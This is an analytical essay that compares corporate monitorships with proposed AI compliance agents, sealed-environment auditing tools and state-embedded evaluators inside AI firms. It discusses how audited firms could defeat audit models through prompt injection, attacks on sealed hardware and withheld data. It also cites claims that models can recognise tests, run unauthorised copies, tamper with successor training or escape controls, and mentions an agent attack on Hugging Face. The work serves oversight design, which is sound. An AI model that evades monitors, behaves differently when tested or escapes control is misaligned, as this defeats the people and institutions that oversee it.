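# What the record of corporate monitorships suggests for AI compliance agents inside firms

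## What corporate monitors do and what an AI compliance agent would do

A corporate monitor is an outsider, most often a lawyer, whom a prosecutor, regulator or court places inside a company that has broken the law. The monitor checks whether the company is carrying out the reforms it promised and reports back to the authority, usually at the company's expense. This arrangement is called a monitorship, and American authorities have used it since the 1990s at companies as different as Boeing, KPMG and Western Union. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have AI systems with access to a firm's records do some of this monitoring, or would put human evaluators inside the companies that build AI. Monitorships offer experience with a similar arrangement, in which an outsider works inside a firm that would usually prefer not to have one.

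### Why some settlements come with a monitor

A monitorship usually begins with a settlement. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges against a company but don't pursue them while it pays penalties and reforms itself. They drop the charges if the company keeps its promises for the agreed term. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they make the same bargain without filing charges. Some guilty pleas also come with monitors, as do some civil settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets.

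Ford and Hess reported in *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (2009) that some observers considered these settlements a "stroke of genius" because prosecutors got the admission of guilt and the reforms they would have wanted from a conviction, without a full investigation or a trial. Critics found the terms too lenient or feared that monitors would act without restraint. But a promise to reform is hard to check from outside. Prosecutors can see whether a company has paid a fine, but they cannot easily see whether a sales office abroad has stopped paying bribes, and they have little reason to rely on the word of a company that has just admitted to bribery. Veronica Root Martinez of Duke University writes in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that authorities impose monitors when they lack confidence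 that a company can fix its own problems.

Other people also check on companies, and they answer to different parties. An internal compliance officer is an employee whom management can promote, overrule or dismiss. An auditor works under contract to the company and gives a yearly opinion on whether its accounts are fair. Honest companies need auditors as much as dishonest ones do. A bank examiner is a public official with a legal right to inspect a bank whether or not it has done anything wrong. A special master assists a judge within a lawsuit and may hold hearings or calculate damages. A monitor is a private person doing a public task, and is not an employee or agent of either the company, which pays for the work, or the government, which reads the reports.

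### A monitorship from start to finish

Suppose a medical-device maker admits that its distributors bribed hospital officials abroad and signs a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors who want a monitor first need their supervisors' approval and the concurrence of the head of the Criminal Division. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) requires the agreement to set out the monitor's qualifications, responsibilities and term, how the parties will choose and, if necessary, replace the monitor, and the limits on fees. The company proposes a few candidates, the department picks one, and the parties try to finish the selection within 60 business days of signing the agreement.

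A monitor is independent of the company and is not its lawyer, so attorney-client privilege does not cover their communications, and a document the company hands over may lose whatever protection it had. Winston Taylor's *Building Trust From Day One* (2026), written by lawyers at a firm with a monitorship practice, reports that companies therefore worry about their secrets from the first day and that settlements often require everyone to keep the monitor's reports confidential.

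The monitor then prepares a work plan, which lists the subjects the monitor's team will examine, the data it will collect, the offices it will visit and the dates for draft reports. At the device maker, the plan might cover distributor contracts, commission payments and the sales offices in three countries. A sensible monitor asks the company for comments, partly because staff often know where the weak spots are, but the monitor decides what goes into the plan.

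The company must then open its records and make its people available. General questions about how the business works seldom cause trouble. According to the Winston Taylor lawyers, resistance starts when the monitor asks about the old wrongdoing or about complaints from current whistleblowers, because managers fear a second investigation of matters they have just paid to settle. The monitor needs to know what went wrong to judge whether the company has fixed it, but is not there to reopen the case. Some tests must be unannounced so that nobody can prepare for them.

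The monitor writes periodic reports. The company usually sees a draft, corrects factual errors and says which recommendations it thinks are impractical or too expensive. The monitor must consider these objections but need not accept them, and the government may have to settle any remaining disputes. For example, the device maker's monitor might recommend a cap on distributors' commissions, and the company might propose requiring a second signature on large payments instead. Under Galeotti's rules, the company, the monitor and the prosecutors also meet at least twice a year.

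A monitor should report some discoveries to the government without first trying to settle them inside the company. These include dangers to public health or the environment, crimes, obstruction of justice and anything that involves senior management. With lesser problems, the monitor may let the company investigate first, because part of the monitor's job is to assess how the company responds.

Most monitorships last between 18 and 36 months, according to Ford and Hess. The government ends a monitorship when it decides the company can meet its obligations without help, and some agreements let a company exit early if it reaches set benchmarks. In every Criminal Division settlement, with or without a monitor, company leaders must also personally certify, under penalty of law, that they have an effective compliance program in place. Galeotti considers this certification a strong incentive by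 itself, and asks prosecutors what a monitor would add.

The Winston Taylor chapter is practitioners' advice and describes a monitorship that goes well. Ford and Hess, however, interviewed monitors, regulators and compliance consultants and found that decisions about scope, selection, conduct and follow-up each tended to narrow the monitor's job. The resulting monitorships were "significantly less ambitious" than the government's announcements had suggested.

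### Where monitors came from

Courts have long delegated work to private individuals. Anthony Barkow and Michael Ross, in Global Investigations Review's *Guide to Monitorships* (2022), trace the practice to the special masters of sixteenth-century England, who sold property, audited accounts and heard evidence for the courts. American judges later appointed overseers for prisons, schools and police departments that had lost or settled lawsuits over how they were run.

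The closer precedent for the corporate monitor is the union trustee. Between 1982 and 2004, the Justice Department brought at least 20 civil racketeering cases against labor unions influenced by organized crime, and in almost all of them a court appointed an outsider to see reforms through. Ford and Hess describe some trustees who could negotiate contracts and call strikes, and others who could not even expel corrupt members. Nearly all were former prosecutors. They published no reports and rarely spoke to one another, so each had to work out a strategy alone, and some succeeded while others failed. Many of the corporate monitors whom Ford and Hess interviewed believed that their role descended from these trusteeships.

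The SEC arrived at something similar by another route. Before 1984 it had very little power to fine anyone, so it relied on remedies inside the company. From at least the 1960s it asked courts to put receivers in charge of firms that had broken securities law. But receivers frightened customers and investors, so companies preferred to accept independent directors, a "special counsel" with power to investigate, or an adviser who could only make recommendations.

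Two cases then set the pattern for corporate monitors. In 1994 Prudential Securities, a brokerage that had misled thousands of investors about an oil and gas fund, signed what some regard as the first deferred prosecution agreement. It set up a hotline for anonymous complaints and added an "independent ombudsman" to its board for three years to find facts and report any crimes to the Justice Department every quarter.

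The monitor's job grew at WorldCom, a telecoms company that had overstated its income by $11 billion. The SEC at first wanted a monitor only to preserve documents and stop improper payments to executives. The court soon let the monitor, former SEC chairman Richard Breeden, review how WorldCom governed itself, with the consent of the SEC and the company. Breeden made 78 recommendations, including a ten-year limit on directors' service, and the board accepted all of them in 2003. Most monitors since then have had the Prudential ombudsman's task, and many have also had some of Breeden's.

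### When the Justice Department appoints monitors, 2008 to 2026

Barkow and Ross, using a University of Virginia count, report that the Justice Department's deferred and non-prosecution agreements led to about five monitors a year between 2001 and 2007. The department had no general policy on monitors until March 2008, when it issued one after an outcry over a few appointments, including that of former Attorney General John Ashcroft. In it, Craig Morford, then Acting Deputy Attorney General, told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefit to the company and the public against the cost and the disruption to the business. The pace hardly changed afterward, and the department appointed at least 51 more monitors between January 2008 and January 2017.

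In October 2018 Brian Benczkowski, the head of the Criminal Division, tightened the test for monitors, telling prosecutors to favor one only where they could point to a demonstrated need and a clear benefit relative to the burden. He denied wanting to "kill all the monitors", and the yearly counts are inconclusive: Global Investigations Review's guide gives one monitor for 2018, at least six for 2019, two for 2020 and one for 2021.

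The Biden administration then again expressed support for monitors, in October 2021 and in 2023. The Justice Department's Fraud Section, which handles foreign bribery and market fraud, imposed five in 2022. According to Winston Taylor, it imposed none in 2023 or 2024, though the official position still favored them.

Galeotti's memorandum of May 2025 narrowed the policy. Prosecutors must now consider whether the crime might recur in a way that significantly harms US interests, whether another regulator can supervise the company, how sound the company's compliance program and culture are at the time of settlement, and whether the company can test its own controls. Subject to Inquiry's *DOJ Signals Shift in White Collar Enforcement* (2025) reports that Galeotti also said the department would review existing monitorships and might cut them back or end them. Six months later, some had ended early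 and others continued, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025). Winston Taylor counts one new Fraud Section monitorship for 2025, while the lawyer Sean Tonolli finds none in any of that year's resolutions.

In March 2026 the department adopted a single corporate crime policy for all its offices except the Antitrust Division (Sidley, *DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division Issues Inaugural Memorandum*). A company that reports its own misconduct and fully cooperates gets no monitor (Debevoise & Plimpton, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). A company that narrowly misses the conditions for the best terms also avoids a monitor, and receives 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the guideline fine (Paul, Weiss, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*). Prosecutors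 keep their discretion in all other cases.

From Morford to Galeotti, the department has objected that monitors are expensive and interfere with lawful business, but it has hardly disputed that they can be useful. Much of the appeal of an automated monitor is that it might avoid both the expense and the interference.

### What an AI compliance agent would do

An AI compliance agent is an AI system with standing access to a firm's records or systems that checks conduct against rules and reports what it finds. At the device maker, such an agent could read every payment to every distributor on the day it was made, whereas a monitor's team would check a sample and visit a few offices. The agent would cover the testing and part of the reporting, but much of a monitor's time goes to other work, such as persuading a hostile board or arguing with prosecutors over which reforms are worth the money.

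A firm could also install an agent when no offense has occurred, and a regulator could require one across a whole industry, whereas monitors have gone into companies that authorities already had reason to distrust. Evidence about monitorships therefore comes from troubled firms under legal threat, and it may not fully apply to ordinary firms that face no such threat.

The word "agent" covers very different arrangements, which could all use the same underlying model. They differ in who selects the agent, what it can read, what it may output, and who receives the output.

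A firm-run agent monitors the firm that chooses it, configures it and reads its output. The device maker's head of compliance licenses a language model, connects it to the payment system and staff email, and writes its instructions. Each morning the agent sends a list of suspicious payments to the head of compliance, who can narrow the instructions, disconnect the email or ignore the list without anyone outside the firm knowing. The agent is a tool for the internal compliance officer and has the same weakness as the officer.

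On December 3, 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI, which the department now officially calls "Super Intelligence". According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the guidance concerns a company's control over its AI in general, and the department says it does not want to be a "general regulator" of the technology. Still, the guidance seems to cover compliance work that a company hands to an AI agent.

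*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors are to ask what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the records permit a reliable account of the instructions, warnings and actions. An instruction to "follow the law" does not by itself show that a control works. A company that wanted credit for its agent would presumably have to show what the agent flagged and what people did in response.

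With a jointly agreed agent, the firm and an outside party set the task and the outputs together, and neither can change them alone. Suppose the agent's only task under the device maker's settlement is to check whether any distributor received more than its contract allows. The company and the prosecutors approve the model together, let it read contracts and payments but not email, and limit its output to a payment number and a yes or no, which both sides receive at the same time. To prove that nobody has swapped the program, they might run it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps data hidden and can prove which program ran. This design is the closest to a monitorship, which also rests on terms that a company and an authority have negotiated.

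A public authority chooses a regulator-run agent, places it inside the firm and controls it. In this design, a health regulator picks the model, and the law requires the device maker to connect it to payments, email and whatever else the regulator names. Alerts go to the regulator's staff, and the device maker may first hear of a suspicious payment when an investigator calls. The agent's human counterpart is a bank examiner rather than a corporate monitor, so the history of monitorships is a less direct guide to this design.

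Any of these agents would raise false positives, flags on conduct that broke no rule. The design determines who has to deal with them: the firm's own staff, both parties, or a public office that may already be short-staffed.

### Where the proposals disagree

Supporters of AI compliance agents argue that software can read everything, costs little to run, and can be limited to reporting what the parties have agreed it may report. Others want the state to send embedded evaluators, outside human experts who work inside an AI company to assess its models and safety practices, because they think judging such practices takes someone who can ask a question and then doubt the answer. A third group expects capture under both arrangements, meaning that the monitor comes to serve the interests of the firm it watches. This group does not want the public to rely on any monitor, human or automated, that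 depends on the firm for its information.

Five questions divide them, and monitorships supply at least some evidence on each:

1. Does monitoring reduce misconduct, and does the effect outlast the monitor? (The little research there is suggests that it often fades, as Root Martinez notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.)
2. Who chooses the monitor, and who pays?
3. How can a firm weaken the monitoring from within while appearing to cooperate?
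4. What does monitoring cost, including the hours that staff spend answering questions and clearing false positives?
5. Who sees the findings, and does anyone have to act on them?

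## The case for placing AI monitors inside firms

At the device maker, a bribe paid the week after a human monitor's visit might go unnoticed until the next visit. An AI compliance agent that reads every payment would at least see it. After setup, each check costs little more than the computing time, so the company could run the agent every night.

Supporters care about secrecy as much as coverage. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes auditors today as choosing between full disclosure and "trust-me" assurances from the firm. A human monitor who has read a company's product plans cannot forget them on request, which is one reason companies under monitorships worry about their secrets. Software can read a file, answer one question about it and erase everything else. If a company could be sure that only the agreed answer would be released, it would have less reason to resist monitoring,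 and outsiders might get answers from records that no company would show to a person.

Two legal scholars have worked out the argument about expense, and several computer scientists have tried to build systems that keep the secrets.

### Automated compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. They place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how heavily to regulate AI. They write mainly about rules for AI companies but expect the same change in other industries, where compliance spending is large. They cite estimates that financial institutions in the US and Canada spend $61 billion on financial crime compliance, and that an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulatory tasks.

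O'Keefe and Frazier expect software at an AI company to test models for dangerous abilities, attack them to find weaknesses, watch for security incidents and report those to regulators. At companies of any kind, it could track changes in the law, turn new rules into internal procedures, file required reports, train employees and correspond with officials. It could not guard a data center, replace people where a rule calls for human testers, or shorten a waiting period. If the law made a developer hold back a new model for six months, better software would not reduce the cost of the delay. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore expect larger remaining costs than does the law professor Paul Ohm, who has argued that AI will bring the cost of compliance close to zero.

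Legislators who believe the forecast could still impose a rule before the software exists, leaving firms to bear the full cost of compliance until it does. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the work of complying with it.

Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without authorization. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that would either raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent or halve the cost of engineering one. Human experts do much of this assessment today, which large developers can afford but small ones may not be able to. The law would therefore take effect only a month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a tool could tell which models it covers. The tool would have to be available to every regulated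 firm on fair terms for at most $10,000 per evaluation, and produce a summary that a person could check. It could wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of the models outside the law and miss no more than 1 percent of those inside it.

If ten models in a thousand fell under the law, a tool that just met the standard would catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about ten of the other 990. About half of its flags would be wrong, so somebody would have to read the summaries.

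Many AI laws and bills limit costs by exempting smaller developers, for instance those below a threshold of training compute. A trigger would cap the cost for every firm the law covers and promise a market to whoever built the tool. The main danger is delay. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that dangerous abilities may arrive before the compliance software does, and that officials would find it hard to measure how much a tool saves. AI companies are also among those best able to build such a tool, and the ones that dislike the rule would have a reason not to. The idea suits general rules better than settlements, because prosecutors who have caught a company paying bribes can hardly postpone its reforms until software improves.

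O'Keefe and Frazier would also let firms use approved tools as evidence of compliance. A firm that ran one properly might face fewer inspections, or regulators might presume it had obeyed the rules unless someone showed otherwise. In the strongest version, proper use would be conclusive proof of reasonable care and would block negligence suits. A firm would lose this protection if it manipulated the tool or gave it incomplete or misleading information.

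But someone has to discover the manipulation, and here the firm installs the officially approved tool, supplies its data and runs it. Approval shows that the tool can work, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular firm gave it the right records. The agent may also give in to the managers who instruct it.

If firms automated their compliance and regulators did not, officials would presumably receive more reports than they could read. O'Keefe and Frazier want agencies to automate some of their own work too. An agency's system could answer a firm's request for guidance almost at once, or compare many more versions of a draft rule than the staff could. It could also keep officials from reading the firm's confidential information unless that information mattered in a later dispute. O'Keefe and Frazier think people should keep doing many governance tasks, and they describe their overall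 claim that AI will reduce compliance costs in some cases as "fairly modest".

### The auditor in a box

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) also proposes a design for a machine that reads confidential records for outsiders without showing them the records. The machine is a jointly agreed agent that runs an open language model, which anyone can download and inspect, inside a trusted execution environment and does only what both sides have signed. Rinberg suggests that an outside auditor could use it for repeated checks on an AI company, with an answer as short as one yes or no a week.

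Suppose an AI company has promised not to train its models on patients' medical records, and an outside auditor wants to check every week. The auditor first spends time inside the company, with access to its data and part of its code. The auditor needs to learn where training data comes from and which systems it passes through, because a check in the wrong place would find nothing.

The two sides then write and sign a plan that lists the input data, every step of ordinary code, every instruction to the model and the permitted outputs. They would probably argue most at this stage, where they have to decide whether a record with the name removed still counts, and what to do about case reports from medical journals or text that another model wrote from real records. Rinberg compares the work to drafting a contract and thinks people will need better tools for it, especially for checking how an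 instruction will work on data they have not yet seen.

Next, the auditor needs proof that the company is running the agreed program. When the sealed environment starts, the processor computes a hash of the program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash with a key that stays in the hardware, and the auditor compares the result with the hash of the published program. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a standard way to stop the company from replaying an old proof, in which the auditor sends a new random number with each request and the signature must cover that number too.

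Each week the company encrypts its new training data so that only the sealed environment can open it. The model checks whether each document contains a patient's record. Ordinary code then reduces the results to a single bit, 1 if the model found any such record and 0 if it found none. Because this code can release nothing else, the auditor learns at most 52 bits a year, whatever the model outputs.

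This protects the company very well, but a 1 looks the same whether the model found one stray record or ten million. Rowstron's similar system is less strict. An outside party may ask about 40 questions in a session and receives one of four answers to each (true, false, unsure or error). Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session can reveal at most about 80 bits. That is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model, but the outsider can follow up on a suspicious answer.

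Suppose the check returns a 1 in the ninth week, and the company believes it is a false positive. Rinberg reasons that if a flag is wrong, some fact must show it, and that the company has a strong motive to produce that fact. The company can appeal within a set time. It can make a small correction to the data and repeat the check, for example if a garbled heading made a drug catalog look like a patient's chart. Or it can propose a further question that the auditor accepts as fair, such as whether the "patient" is an invented character from a nursing textbook. The sealed environment also runs the appeal under signed instructions, to prevent the company from using it to smuggle data out or the auditor from using it to widen the inquiry.

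A dishonest company might use appeals to look for an edit that gets real records past the model. To counter this, Rinberg proposes a public ledger that lists every appeal, including failed ones. When an appeal succeeds, the model adds a few words about the change, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A company that was probing the system would leave a long series of rejected appeals in the ledger, rather than the occasional quick correction expected from an honest company.

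Rinberg believes this process can settle "basically any dispute", and that the parties can therefore make the model more sensitive. This seems too optimistic. Evidence that would clear a company may be impossible to find among millions of documents, and every appeal takes up staff time. The model that made the mistake may also judge the appeal. To appeal, the company has to know which document caused the flag, so it would have to receive more information than the auditor does. That information would also help a dishonest company learn what the model misses.

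Even if the check returned zero every time for a year, that would show only that the submitted data was clean. The company could be training another model on patient records in a different building. So in Rinberg's scheme, the box covers the weeks between visits by a human auditor, who confirms that the check still receives the real training data and looks for new questions to automate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set a precedent for such visits by placing a tester inside the AI company Anthropic.

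### Where the design could fail

All of this depends on the processor keeping the data it holds secret. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) cite several published attacks on sealed environments, and their own design requires both sides to trust the hardware maker. They suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which proof to believe. But this would also put the firm's data at greater risk, since one compromised chip would be enough to leak it.

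A company can also fool the model. Because the model is open, the company can download a copy and practice until it finds a text that reliably produces the answer it wants. This attack, called prompt injection, plants words in the data that the model treats as an instruction. Rinberg suggests choosing at random among several models for each run, so that an attack would have to work on all of them, and letting each side put its own secret detector in front of the model. Rowstron accepts that some attacks will succeed and relies on the threat of punishment. His system hashes every file before the audit starts and logs everything the model reads, so a company that plants an instruction leaves signed evidence of it. But the company normally keeps that log private, and an auditor who had been fooled would have little reason to demand it.

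Even without an attack, the model has to be good enough for the task, and Rowstron's experiment gives some idea of how good current models are. He took 21 published computer science papers with public code, treated the code as private, and had the system check whether it matched the paper. When he deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered no every time. With the right papers, a few answers were unexpected but looked correct on inspection.

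The system did less well on the more subjective questions of whether the code was complete, whether it was of production quality and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers should not depend on which paper the system was given, yet 18 of the 63 changed when the paper did. Rowstron attributes this to borderline cases, and notes that he did not check every verdict by hand. An agent would probably do better with "did this distributor receive more than the contract allows?" than with the many compliance rules that depend on words like "adequate" and "reasonable".

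A capable model may lack the information it needs. In Rinberg's example, the records inside the box may not be enough for a model to understand the software that divides up a data center's computing power. In the medical example, a folder called "partner set 4" might contain nothing to show that it came from a hospital.

The hardest problem is data that the firm never submits. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* offers a partial solution. The firm gives the outside party signed hashes of its records but keeps the records. Later, the outside party picks hashes at random and requires the firm to put the matching records into a secure environment for examination. The firm cannot swap in a clean record, because the substitute's hash would not match. If 1 percent of the records broke the rule, 300 random picks would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

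This brings back sampling, which AI was supposed to make unnecessary, and it doesn't cover records that the firm never hashed. The design therefore also taps the firm's network. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the security of those taps depends on cross-checks and physical monitoring. That may be workable in a data center, where nearly all the relevant activity passes over the network, but a tap at the device maker would not detect a distributor handing cash to a hospital official.

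### What people have built and tested

Rinberg's prototype runs in a real sealed environment, but it is still a demonstration and does not check training data. In Rinberg's example, a user uploads her chats with an AI system, and the AI company may ask only what share of them concerned work. Nobody with a motive to break the prototype has tried to, and it is not yet secure, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data.

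Rowstron works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds research. His audits took between 20 and 85 minutes for each set of code, which is fast enough for weekly or even nightly checks. His computer lacked the sealed hardware, so he simulated it, and he used a Gemini model on Google's servers to read the code. A firm that used this version would keep its files from the outside auditor but would send parts of them to Google. Rowstron also offers a version that runs a smaller model inside the sealed environment, but he says the smaller model reasons less well.

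Sealed computing used to be slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge (2025) ran standard safety tests on a small Llama model in a real sealed environment. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) cost $5.80, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the gap arose because their sealed environment could not use graphics processors. Newer hardware removes that limit, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Nvidia measurements showing a computing overhead of less than 5 percent.

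Some questions need more than a yes-or-no answer. For example, two banks might want to know which kinds of money laundering appear in both of their lists of suspicious accounts, without showing each other the lists. Duddu and He built a prototype for such tasks and found that sealing a model is not enough, because it can repeat or paraphrase the secret data in its answers. They trained the model to resist revealing the data and added a filter that rewrites revealing answers. This made leakage negligible, while the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. These defenses matter more than the one-bit limit for a monitor that has to explain what it found.

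The most realistic trial of sealed evaluation among these projects took place in the summer of 2026, when Google DeepMind let the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google could not see. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that outside tests usually force one side to take a risk. Either the evaluators reveal their questions, which could then end up in training data, or the company hands over its model. In this trial, the questions and the model were encrypted and placed in a sealed environment after both sides had approved the code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, including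 GPT-2, which was already five years old.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers in its part of the trial. AVERI took no payment for the work. It gave Google a confidential report and published no score, so although the public learned that the method works, it learned nothing about how safe the model is.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. AVERI accepted that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted" because rebuilding the model's software from open parts would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not independently rebuild some parts of the operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the proof of which program ran, so AVERI had to rely partly on the company whose model it was testing. The main bottleneck was the human work on legal agreements and code review.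 That work could be spread over a long series of checks, but a company and an auditor who distrusted each other would probably need even more of it.

Other projects would give outsiders deeper access. Tinfoil (2026), which sells sealed computing, describes work with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on running an auditor's tests directly against a developer's model inside a sealed environment. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting evaluators examine a model's internal computations, with limits on what they can take away. This might reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss.

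All of these projects examine models, code or sample data. None put an AI compliance agent inside a working firm to monitor its conduct over time, and none reports a firm hosting an agent it did not control. Google's pilot comes closest, but in AVERI's part of it people did the judging, and the evaluation needed Google's consent. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, whoever hosts the sealed environment can switch it off.

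## The case for human evaluators placed inside firms by the state

Supporters of embedded evaluators want the state to give these evaluators a right to stay inside AI companies, similar to that of bank examiners, whom a bank cannot lawfully remove. A company can switch off a sealed environment on its own premises, and it can stop inviting an outside auditor whose questions it dislikes. Supporters also doubt that software could do the job alone.

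Suppose an AI company has promised to monitor every model it runs internally, and a jointly agreed agent confirms each night that the monitoring software is on. An evaluator with a desk in the building might hear over lunch that one team has been running a new model on a separate group of computers. The evaluator can ask who approved this and request the logs if the answer seems doubtful. Nobody could have written questions about those computers into the agent's instructions, because nobody outside the team knew they existed.

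The logs might fit either a careless experiment or deliberate evasion of the rules. To tell which, the evaluator has to consider how people explain themselves and what the team has done before. Someone then has to decide whether to make the company stop. Stopping could cost the company a great deal of money, so it will want to know who made the decision and how to challenge it. A court or a legislature can hold a public official to account, but not a language model. Supporters can still let AI read the logs, as long as a person with public authority chooses what to look for and answers for the conclusion.

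### Why testing a finished model is too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use new models internally long before they sell them. During that period, a model with unintended goals might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

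Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do after a warning. Testing only the model would miss this. Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing holds regardless of who does the evaluation.

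### Inspectors who already work this way

The US government already employs people with standing access to firms in other industries. In *Regulatory Monitors* (2019), the law professor Rory Van Loo describes engineers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and others who regularly collect private information from firms that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Van Loo studied all 19 large federal regulators using staff manuals, budget requests, job postings and interviews.

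These inspectors often gained their powers after a disaster or scandal. Lawmakers sent inspectors into meatpacking plants after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the vermin there. The Interior Department doubled the number of its offshore energy inspectors after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig sank in 2010. EPA inspectors can enter private premises without suspicion if the visit is part of a neutral general plan, while police generally need a warrant or probable cause.

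Regulatory monitors can do a lot without filing a lawsuit. They can issue a warning or a citation, and some can order a food factory or a drilling operation to shut down at once. At many agencies they can investigate, bring formal charges and reach settlements worth millions of dollars. They can also visit a firm more often, which takes up its time and money even if they find nothing. Some ask for internal changes even when nobody has clearly broken the law, for example because a firm's process for reviewing legal complaints is likely to miss future violations. A banker who deceives an examiner can also go to prison.

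An evaluator with such powers would be much more likely to get a straight answer than a guest. An AI agent run by a regulator could be backed by the same powers, but an official would still have to choose between a warning and a shutdown. Van Loo also cautions that the public cannot see most of these decisions, courts often cannot review them, and a president or an agency director can expand or dismantle this kind of monitoring fairly easily.

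### The proposals in California and Congress

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53, California's existing law on advanced AI, enacted in 2025, as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies power to check their claims. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2026) argues in *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* that the law leaves too much to the companies. It is unclear, for instance, whether SB 53 required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack to the government, and much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary disclosure.

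Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, also called AB 1, on December 7, 2026. Under the bill, the state would assign embedded evaluators to "large frontier developers", companies that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development of the most advanced models. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) calls them third-party auditors, which suggests that they would come from outside organizations rather than the civil service. The bill summary from Bauer-Kahan's office does not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. Their independence will depend largely on those details.

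The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or to disclose information about it. An evaluator who found that a model had escaped the company's controls would presumably have to persuade that office to issue one. Developers would have to report such incidents to the government within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, which fits Apollo's argument about timing.

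The bill has influential backers, though the legislature has not yet voted on it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and that the state's attorney general formally co-sponsors it. Mowshowitz supports the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems.

The federal SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19, 2026, and Targeted News Service reported that they released the text of a discussion draft on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties, emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to adopt stronger rules. Maloy, the only Republican among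 them, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

Under a bill described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators inside AI companies would test each model before it was used internally or released. They would presumably draw public salaries and report to the new regulator that the bill would create in the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The department's AI standards center, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Two rival bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organizations.

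The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, so it is further from becoming law than the California bill. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a dedicated team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to the company's facilities and to its models during development. They would check whether safeguards matched each model's risk and protected the model from theft and misuse. They would stay out of content moderation and business decisions. One precedent is the Defense Contract Management Agency, which stations staff inside weapons factories to watch the work as it happens.

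### How much an evaluator has to see

An evaluator who sees only what the company chooses to show can't conclude much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how far an auditor has to rely on the company's own claims.

At the first level, auditors spend limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all developers of advanced models. If a company said it monitored all internal use of its models, auditors at this level might test the monitoring software but would mostly have to believe the company about where it was installed.

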